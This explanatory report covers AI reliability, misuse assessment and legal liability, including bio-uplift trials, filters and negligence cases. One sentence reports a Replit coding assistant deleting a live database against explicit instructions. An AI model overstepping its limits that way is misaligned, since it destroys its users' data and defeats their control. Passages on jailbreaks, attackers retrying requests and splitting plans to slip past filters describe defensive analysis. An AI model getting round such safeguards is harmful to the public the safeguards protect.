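The runs also varied in ways that a pass rate does not capture. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, particularly on general assistant work. An unusual order may be harmless in drafting a letter, but it is a bigger problem for an auditor who must confirm that a customer-service agent checked a caller's identity before changing a booking.

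Small error rates add up when an agent has to get every step right. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 independent steps without error about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To do so 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

Real steps are seldom independent. If 1% of tasks went wrong at every step and the rest never did, the success rate per step would still be 99%, but 99% of tasks would finish correctly. Agents may also repair their own mistakes. If a check corrected nine out of ten errors, the effective error rate per step would drop to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps would rise to about 90%. The 37% figure is therefore a good reason to distrust a high score on single steps, but developers need to test long tasks to find out how often they succeed.

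### Changed conditions and monitoring

The next step is to disturb the system on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the names and formats of data, and had a language model write five new wordings of every instruction. Most models handled broken tools and altered formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, even though phrases like "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing, and the effect varied considerably between models. The researchers found this counterintuitive, since one might expect technical faults to be harder to handle. They also caution that they tested only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice, so the good scores for faults and formats may overstate how robust the agents are.

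*Defining AI Agents* adds robustness to deliberate attack as a separate property. An attacker looks for inputs that make a system fail, so a low error rate on ordinary cases is little evidence that the system can withstand an attack.

Even a thorough test covers the system and its surroundings only as they were when the test was run. The hospital may start admitting older patients, or the supplier may replace the model. After a replacement, the count behind the rule of three has to start again, because 500 correct prescriptions from the old version put no bound on the new version's error rate. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because of such changes.

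Checking only a sample of prescriptions is a slow way to find uncommon faults. If the doctors in the acne pilot checked 20 prescriptions a week and a new fault affected one in 100, they would have about an 18% chance of seeing it in any given week and would need about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Complaints and reports of harm can reveal a problem sooner. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion to include both in its monthly reports, along with the numbers of renewals accepted and refused and the rate of agreement with doctors.

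Doctronic's pilot shows how monitoring can lead to changes. Its reviewers generally found the AI too cautious and judged most disagreements to pose mild risk. The changes included outside validation of the reported data and the removal of one drug from the list the AI may renew.

### Guessing and confidence

A mistake is easier to catch if the system signals that it is unsure. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses factual questions to measure how often models guess instead. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. The hallucination rate, as defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is the number of incorrect answers a model gives divided by the number of all its responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

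Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general index, so in this case the more capable model was also more likely to guess.

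The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, not among all its answers. A strong model has fewer questions left to guess on. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score rewards correct answers and penalises incorrect ones, so about 12% of its answers must be wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% correctly and about 5% wrongly, which is 11% of the remaining 42%. The acceptable rate depends on the use, since a student revising for a quiz might prefer Fable 5.2 and a pharmacist might prefer Carbon.

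The same model can also behave differently at different settings. Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort, so a hospital should test the configuration it plans to install. A low rate can also result from refusals, since a model that refused every question would score 0%.

For tasks with many steps, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its own confidence after it finished, then checked the ratings for calibration and discrimination. Ratings are calibrated if they match the success rate, so that tasks rated 80% succeed 80% of the time. They discriminate if successes receive higher ratings than failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and rates every one 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify the failures.

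Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on customer service but not on general assistant work, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The study ended with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better. But the result suggests that having an agent hand over the tasks it is unsure of may not be enough to make it safe.

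### Safer design

Guide 51 ranks safer design first, then safeguards, then information for users. For a learned system, safer design mostly means limiting what it can do. The acne system can't invent a treatment. Legion's system can't issue a new prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. These limits reduce the harm a mistake can cause, but they don't stop the acne system from choosing the wrong cream or treating a rash that isn't acne.

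Limits work best when they don't depend on the model following instructions. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If the assistant had lacked permission to delete the database, its failure to follow those instructions would have mattered much less.

The other obvious design remedy is to improve the model, but this is less dependable than repairing an ordinary program. A programmer can often find and correct a faulty line, whereas retraining the sepsis alarm on the cases it missed may change its answers for other patients, so the hospital has to repeat the whole test. The hospital also cannot assume that a larger model will be more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

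### Safeguards

One safeguard against the remaining errors is abstention, where the system passes a doubtful case to a person. Legion's system must do this if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. The patient's request is the most dependable trigger because it works even when the system has detected no problem. The other triggers work only if the system detects the signs, and a rule based on the system's confidence works only if that confidence separates correct answers from errors well.

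Abstention also leaves work for others to do. Gemini 4 Argon gives few wrong answers, but it leaves about half of the benchmark's questions without a fully correct answer, and a business that relied on it would need people or other tools for the rest. The sepsis software must also sound an alert when it can't assess a patient, because the nurse will otherwise take its silence to mean that the patient is well.

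Redundancy means having a second system that can catch the first one's errors. If two alarms each miss 10% of sepsis cases independently, only 1% of cases will get past both. But alarms trained on similar records are likely to miss the same patients. If the second alarm missed half of the cases that the first one missed, together they would still miss 5%. If either alarm can alert the nurse, adding a second one also increases false alarms. Among the 980 patients without sepsis, one alarm sounds for 98, and two independent alarms would sound for about 186.

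Running the same system several times is a cheaper form of redundancy, but it only helps with errors that vary between runs. If an alarm has a 90% chance of being right about each patient on each run, a majority vote of three independent runs is right about 97% of the time. If the alarm is wrong about the same patient on every run, voting doesn't help, which is one practical reason to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

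A system fails safely if it limits the damage when it breaks down. If the laboratory stops sending blood results, the sepsis alarm can show a fault light, and the nurses can go back to checking patients every hour. This works for faults that the equipment can detect, but a learned system's wrong answers often look exactly like right ones, so nothing triggers the switch to a safe state. Some tasks also have no entirely safe state, since turning off the alarm leaves the ward without its warnings.

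Human review can catch some of these undetected errors if it comes early enough. In the first stage of the acne pilot, a doctor can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, review comes afterwards, so it can only shorten the harm or prevent the next mistake. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, which a patient can stop using, but it would be a poor safeguard for a drug whose first dose could kill.

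### Information for users

Information helps only if people understand it and can act on it. The hospital's staff should know which patients the alarm was tested on, how many cases it missed and how uncertain that figure is. Specific warnings, such as one about patients whose drugs suppress a fever, are more useful than averages, but the supplier can give them only if the errors follow a pattern.

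Suppliers may also be tempted to add a warning instead of fixing the product. Utah's agreement with Nolla guards against one version of this. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to submit its terms of service to the state before launch and bars it from using them to disclaim liability for medical harm caused by the system's outputs.

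## How is deliberate misuse assessed and reduced?

Suppose a chatbot refuses dangerous requests but gives way at random on one in 10,000. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can keep asking, so this rate is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary errors. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. After 30,000 attempts it is about 95%.

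Real attackers may do better than this because they adjust requests that nearly worked instead of choosing them at random. Once they find a method that works, they can reuse it and share it. They may also do worse, because attempts take time and a provider can stop them early. If the provider closed every account after 50 suspicious requests, each account would have about a 0.5% chance of success, and an attacker would need 200 accounts to make 10,000 attempts.

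An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to misuse. It leaves out how many tries attackers get and how much they learn from each one. It also counts attackers and other users alike, although a dangerous answer given to a novelist, for example, usually does no harm.

### What does the AI add?

An assessment of misuse starts with people instead of test cases. The assessor asks who might attack, what they could do without the AI, how much the AI adds to that, and how well the safeguards hold against someone trying to get past them.

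If the hospital's sepsis software gained a chat window that answered questions about any patient's record, the likely attackers would be a nosy employee and a thief with a stolen password. Both could already open records one at a time, but the chat window would let them list every patient with a certain diagnosis in seconds. Testers would need to check whether the software verifies the user's permission for each record, however the user words the question. Better performance makes this risk worse because accurate answers are more useful to an attacker.

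Researchers call the added ability that a model gives a malicious user "uplift". Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 describes it as help towards serious harm that the person couldn't have got from other sources, such as a search engine. Estimates of uplift depend heavily on which other sources the assessor considers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Reflection's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, which people could already use. A few novices wrote plans for a biological weapon using one model or the other, and Reflection concluded that neither gave them material help. It also acknowledged a small sample, a significant outlier and a result that was not statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence against a difference between the models.

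Comparing a new model with an existing one is a reasonable way to assess what one more release would change. But if every developer did this and each new model added 10% to what attackers could do, each release would look minor, even though ten in a row would multiply attackers' ability by about 2.6. Someone also needs to compare the newest model with no AI at all.

### Trials with novices

The largest laboratory trial of this kind did make that comparison. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) of mid-2025, with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory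 recreates a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, and even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

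A study of computer-based tasks had a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biological problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also been tested without AI on four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, participants knew whether they had been given AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and solving these problems on a computer falls far short of building a working weapon.

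One explanation, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) favours, is that AI helps more with digital analysis than with work done by hand. The participants' ratings fit this, since both groups in the laboratory trial found YouTube more useful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the participants' chats and notebooks, which showed that the models had often given wrong advice. On one task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, but only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so counting all 56 overstates how many failed for lack of practical skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

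That is a serious limitation for anyone using the 2025 result now. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, counted four frontier models released while the trial was running. Its post on the trial's lessons also notes that the trial addressed only one threat, a novice working in a laboratory. Expert teams are harder to recruit and study, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents can help experts test many more designs than before. Paid volunteers also do not behave quite like attackers, who may have more time and stronger motives but also have to obtain materials and avoid the police.

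Even a precise ratio wouldn't measure risk, which also depends on how much harm each success does. If 1,000 people attempted some crime and one would succeed without AI, a 1.4-fold increase would mean 1.4 expected successes. The extra 0.4 would hardly matter for credit card fraud, but for an engineered epidemic it could mean an enormous increase in expected deaths.

### Refusals, filters, monitoring, access and penalties

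The usual first defence is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. When it works, it causes honest users little inconvenience. But the dangerous knowledge remains in the model, and the model has to infer intent from text that a dishonest person may have written.

A filter, often called a classifier, is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and stops the dangerous ones. It is separate from the main model and doesn't rely on that model's judgement. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its filters to stop many requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Because of this margin, someone who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only harmless material.

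A misuse filter with a safety margin also interrupts honest users. If one session in 100,000 is malicious and the filter interrupts 4% of sessions, then in every 100,000 sessions it interrupts 4,000 to stop at most one attacker. A nurse would soon ignore a sepsis alarm with that record, but an automated filter keeps interrupting sessions however many of its alarms are false. This burdens biologists and security engineers whose legitimate questions resemble an attacker's.

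Monitoring can catch misuse that a filter misses, such as a plan that someone has split into many innocent-looking requests. Anthropic keeps the traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find such attacks. This reduces business customers' privacy, and the company has promised to log every time a person looks at the data. Monitoring has produced some results. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, which the company reported in September, where it found scientists using Claude for risky biological research and blocked them. The large trials, by contrast, studied novices. Gounder's main worry is that no law required Anthropic to act.

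A provider can also limit who gets access to the model. This is the strictest control because it stops most attackers before their first attempt, but it shuts out most people who would have used the model well. It depends on the provider's ability to tell the two groups apart, and an attacker can get around it with a password stolen from a trusted organisation.

Penalties for offenders change the attacker's incentives rather than the model's abilities. An employee who snoops on patient records risks losing their job, and a log of who opened which record makes that threat believable. Penalties do much less to deter attackers whom investigators can't identify or whose own governments protect them. They also come after the harm, so they are a poor main defence against misuse that could kill many people.

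### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used several of these controls in turn during 2026. On April 7, it announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported the company's explanation that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. Defenders who found the flaws first could repair them before attackers had a similar tool.

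Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined public evidence to see whether the model's abilities had been exaggerated, as sceptics suspected. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into an attack. On that ability, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

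Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may simply have searched much harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already searched. Epoch concluded that the abilities were not just hype and that, if they became widely available, companies would probably have to repair flaws much faster.

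These findings support a temporary restriction better than a permanent one. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, other developers would probably reach the same level within about a year, whatever Anthropic did. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, was about three months ahead of the same trend. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public would therefore give defenders some extra months, which would help only if they used the time to make repairs.

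The restriction on general use lasted about two months. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, as it does for most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It lifted the hacking filters for Mythos 5 because security staff need that help for their work.

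Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK institute made progress towards one in a short test. These hours are useful evidence, but they can't be treated like 1,000 correct prescriptions. The rule of three, which turns a run of successes into an upper bound on the failure rate, assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones, whereas attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Anthropic thinks preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can notice them first.

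Within days, Amazon researchers reported a narrower way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both for everyone. It then tested what the method had unlocked and found that several weaker models could do the same things, so the uplift was close to nil. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that stops the reported method more than 99% of the time.

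If exactly 99% of attempts were blocked, someone who made 100 independent attempts would again have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through lacks the detail an attacker would need, and that government testers consider the safeguards extremely strong. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders can repeat its comparison with weaker models. The new filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

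Anthropic concluded from the episode that developers and governments needed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale with four criteria: how much ability the method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. None of these measures how often a model's safeguards fail. A method that works once in 1,000 tries but gives access to everything the model can do could be far more serious than one that always works but only produces what a free model would provide anyway.

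### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because people used it through services that the company and its partners controlled. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can't see who uses a copy, close an account or add a filter later. Users can leave out any filter that came with the model and train the model not to refuse requests.

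Once an open-weight model is published, nobody can recall the copies. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests for each new model in between, reasoning that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem. It says this doesn't work for releases that can't be undone. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to assess it before publication, and should assume that attackers will have the model without its safeguards.

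The remaining defences lie outside the model. Companies can repair their software, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders, though Gounder sees gaps in that screening. Open models also help defenders. Epoch cites a claim by the security company AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Attackers can run the same models, but any defender can use them without an invitation.

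Closed models can also contribute to this problem, since a competitor can collect their answers in bulk and train another model on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic filters for such attempts because the resulting model might reach the public without safeguards.

### The Binance theft

All of this concerns people who misuse an AI system they can legitimately access or download. In October 2026, thieves used an AI tool belonging to their victim, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and stole about $6.3 billion.

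*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's own report. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. In September, the attackers posed as a company that didn't exist and approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, they asked him to download a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to start emptying the wallets.

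The FBI blames a North Korean group for the theft, and North Korea denies the accusation. If the FBI is right, the threat of prison probably did little to deter the thieves. Freezing or intercepting the money achieved more, stopping about $2.85 billion by November 3.

There is a good argument for calling the AI tool's part in this a technical fault rather than a case of misuse. An internal tool's access to other people's systems is a design decision, and engineers can limit it before any attacker appears. A tool with no route to the wallet developers' systems would have been useless for this step, no matter who controlled it. Steimers and Schneider reason similarly when they group security with reliability, and NIST's early draft also classed resilience to attack as a technical characteristic.

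The opposite argument is that the tool may have worked as its designers intended. Nothing in Constantin's account suggests that it malfunctioned. Binance could have tested it on a million requests from honest engineers and found nothing wrong, because the harm came from who was asking. The weakness also has no fixed failure rate, since it depends on how much somebody wants to get in, and billions of dollars attract more patient attackers than a hospital's staff rota would. Landymore's (2026) headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, instead attributes the hack to staff who let AI write their code.

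Both arguments are sound, because one is about the weakness and the other about the attack. A company has to look for such weaknesses the way it would assess misuse, by asking what a thief could do from an employee's laptop, and then fix most of them as engineering faults. Warning staff about fake interviews is worthwhile, but in a large company somebody will eventually believe one, so the design has to allow for that. Repairs can also come too late. Binance noticed the first infection in June, replaced the engineer's computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers knew what his job was and whom he worked with.

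## When is harm from AI the result of negligence?

Nobody at Binance wanted to help the thieves, so the company's part in the theft can't count as deliberate misuse. It could still count as negligence if a reasonable exchange would have done more after finding the first infection. Lawyers in the United States, Britain and other common-law countries use a four-part test for negligence. The person who sues must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

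### Duty, breach, causation and damage

Suppose the sepsis alarm misses a patient, who dies, and the family sues the developer, the hospital and the nurse. Duty is easy to establish here, because all three could foresee that their carelessness might injure a patient. It is much harder to establish when a stranger commits a crime. One woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Courts have long been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime, so a developer has a better chance of disputing duty when somebody misuses its system than when the system malfunctions.

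What counts as a breach depends on what each defendant controls. The developer should test the alarm on the kinds of patients it will monitor, disclose how many cases it misses and correct faults it learns about. A missed case does not prove a breach, since even the best available alarm will miss some. The hospital should try the alarm on its own patients, train its staff and notice when results get worse. It will usually have to pay for any negligence by the nurse too, because employers are liable for what employees do at work. The nurse has to do what a competent nurse would do, which probably includes calling a doctor if the patient is feverish and confused, even when the alarm is silent.

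Many claims that look strong fail on causation. If the hospital skipped its trial but the alarm would have passed, the missing trial made no difference to the patient. The family also has to show that the patient would probably have survived with proper care. Suppose 80 of every 100 such patients survive with prompt treatment and 50 survive with late treatment. Prompt treatment would then have saved 30 of the 50 who die after late treatment, so the delay probably caused any particular death. If 65 survive with late treatment, prompt treatment would have saved only 15 of the 35 who die (43%), and the family would lose under the ordinary rule even though the delay raised the risk of death from 20% to 35%. Some courts soften this rule by compensating patients for the lost chance of survival.

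The last requirement for negligence is damage. A hospital that installs an untested alarm has been careless, but if nobody is harmed, it owes no compensation. A regulator might still penalise it.

### Learned Hand's formula

The phrase "reasonable care" gives little guidance on how much care is enough. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide this in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo while the attendant who should have been aboard was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). The owner is negligent if he omits a precaution for which B < P × L. Hand did not assign figures to B, P or L, but decided that in a crowded wartime harbour it was fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours.

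Suppose a lawyer uses a chatbot to draft a brief. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions that look real. Checking every citation costs $200, and a fabricated one causes a loss of $10,000. If the chance that the brief contains a fabrication is 5%, the expected loss is $500, and the lawyer is negligent under the formula for skipping the check. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is only $100, and skipping the check is not negligent under the formula. The break-even point is 2%. The technical measurement of a system's error rate therefore helps determine whether the person using it was at fault.

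The relevant error rate is the chance that a brief contains at least one invented citation, which rises with the number of citations. If a chatbot invents one citation in 400 and the errors are independent, that chance is about 4.9% for a brief with 20 citations. Under the formula, the lawyer would still have to check a brief of that length unless the chatbot invented no more than about one citation in 1,000. If a supplier advertised the chatbot's citations as "99.75% accurate", the lawyer would still have to check them.

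The loss must also include harm to other people. A lawyer who counts only the likely fine leaves out the client's weakened case and the hours that the opponent and the judge spend searching for a decision that doesn't exist. If these bring the total loss to $100,000, the lawyer should check the brief even if the chance of a fabrication is only 1%.

Cheaper precautions change the result again. Suppose that for $10 a program can look up each citation in a legal database and catch 80% of fabrications. At a 5% risk, the program saves an expected $400, so the lawyer should use it. But it also cuts the remaining risk to 1%, so the formula no longer requires the $200 check by hand. Skipping that check is sensible if the program catches the errors that matter, but not if the chatbot also invents quotations and attributes them to real cases, because a search for the case name won't reveal those.

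The lawyer's knowledge also matters, because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have known at the time. In early 2023 a lawyer could say with some plausibility that he had never heard of chatbots inventing cases, but few judges would accept that now.

### Objections to the formula

The formula is hard to apply, most obviously because people rarely know the numbers. Hand himself conceded two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, that the factors were practically impossible to quantify. American judges usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, rather than to apply the formula. It is more useful for organising an argument about care than for calculating the answer.

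The formula also doesn't account for who bears the loss. A lawyer who skips the $200 check on 100 briefs, each carrying a 1% risk, saves $20,000, and on average one client loses $10,000. Skipping the checks lowers the total cost, but that client never agreed to the risk and can recover nothing under the formula, because the lawyer wasn't negligent. This conflicts with the view of Douglas and colleagues that whoever controls a risk that others bear has an obligation to manage it. A defender of the formula could reply that clients pay for checking through their fees and that many would accept a 1% risk to save $200, which is a good reply if the lawyer asked them.

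Jurors may punish a company for making the comparison that Hand recommended. In experiments that the economist Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to award higher punitive damages against a company that had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the value of the lives it would save. A developer that records its reasons for accepting a certain error rate is following Hand's formula, but jurors could see the record as callous.

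A defendant may also argue that everyone else in the trade leaves out the same precaution. Hand had rejected this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand held that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a new device. By the same reasoning, a hospital could not defend an untested sepsis alarm by showing that other hospitals hadn't tested theirs. The hospital might also one day be negligent for having no alarm, if a good one were cheap.

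The formula is least useful for professional duties that apply regardless of the probability of harm. For example, a judge who finds an invented case in a brief does not need to estimate P or L. A lawyer who signs a brief in a US federal court certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry, and lawyers also have a duty not to mislead the court.

### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

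The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury and his lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 the judge, Kevin Castel, fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance. He fined them for bad faith, because they had kept defending the decisions after the court and the opposing side said they couldn't find them. The original mistake may have been only careless, but refusing to admit it was worse than negligence.

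In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. In his opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. He said he had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve them and checked the result for errors with other AI programs, but had not reread it before filing. The court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, wherever it came from. This rule is much stricter than Hand's formula, since it would apply even if a chatbot invented only one case in a million. The court also refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications.

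Errors can also go unnoticed when each person assumes that someone else has checked. In a 2025 dispute with the insurer State Farm, a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who put its contents into a brief without checking them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong. The retired judge overseeing the matter wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him before he looked up the cases, and he ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000.

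Some judges have decided that fines aren't enough. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, also in 2025, a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers from a large firm and removed them from the case.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of court decisions about invented material, had counted more than 500 by November 2025. By then he was finding two or three a day, up from about two a week early that year. At that rate, the total would now be well over 1,000. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, who have no professional duties of this kind. The count also isn't enough to calculate the probability in Hand's formula, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI and filed without an error, or how many fabrications went unnoticed.

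### Product liability

Unlike negligence, strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective rather than how someone behaved, so even a careful manufacturer can be liable. Douglas and colleagues describe a "culpability gap", in which an AI system does harm and neither its developers nor its users are to blame. The victim would recover nothing in a negligence case, but could recover damages under strict liability if a defect in the system caused the harm.

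American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect makes one unit worse than it was designed to be, a design defect affects every unit, and a product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. In California, a jury can find a design defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The risk-benefit test is much like Hand's formula, except that once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

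This would mean the family of the patient with sepsis no longer had to prove that the developer ignored a warning. They could argue instead that a more sensitive setting would have caught the case. The developer would then have to show that this setting would have done more harm than good by causing extra false alarms.

Strict liability applies only to products, though, and chatbots are hard to classify because they mostly supply words. According to George Mason University's slides on chatbot liability (2026), if courts call a chatbot a product, a well-developed and possibly "highly punitive" body of law will apply. If it is a service or a form of expression, victims will have to rely mainly on negligence. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old boy, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about the design of the chatbot app rather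 than the ideas its characters expressed.

### Benavides v. Tesla

More than one party is often at fault, and many American juries then divide the responsibility by percentage. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

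The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and should have prevented it from running on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator was overriding the car's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the car defective and the warnings inadequate. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It awarded about $129 million in compensatory damages, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

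The jury's percentages compare two different kinds of fault. McGee failed to behave as a reasonable driver would, while the jury judged Tesla on its product. No formula converts one into the other, and another jury could have chosen 20% or 50% on the same evidence. Still, the method lets a jury hold both the driver and the design responsible. Prosecutors had to choose between driver and company after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, and they charged only the safety driver.

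Tesla has appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the award, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, 2026). They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a limit in Florida law. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total to roughly $170 million. The limit would not reduce the punitive damages if the court counts the full $129 million, because three times that is more than the jury awarded. A Florida senator also proposed a law to restrict the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems, but the bill died in committee in March.

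### Raine v. OpenAI

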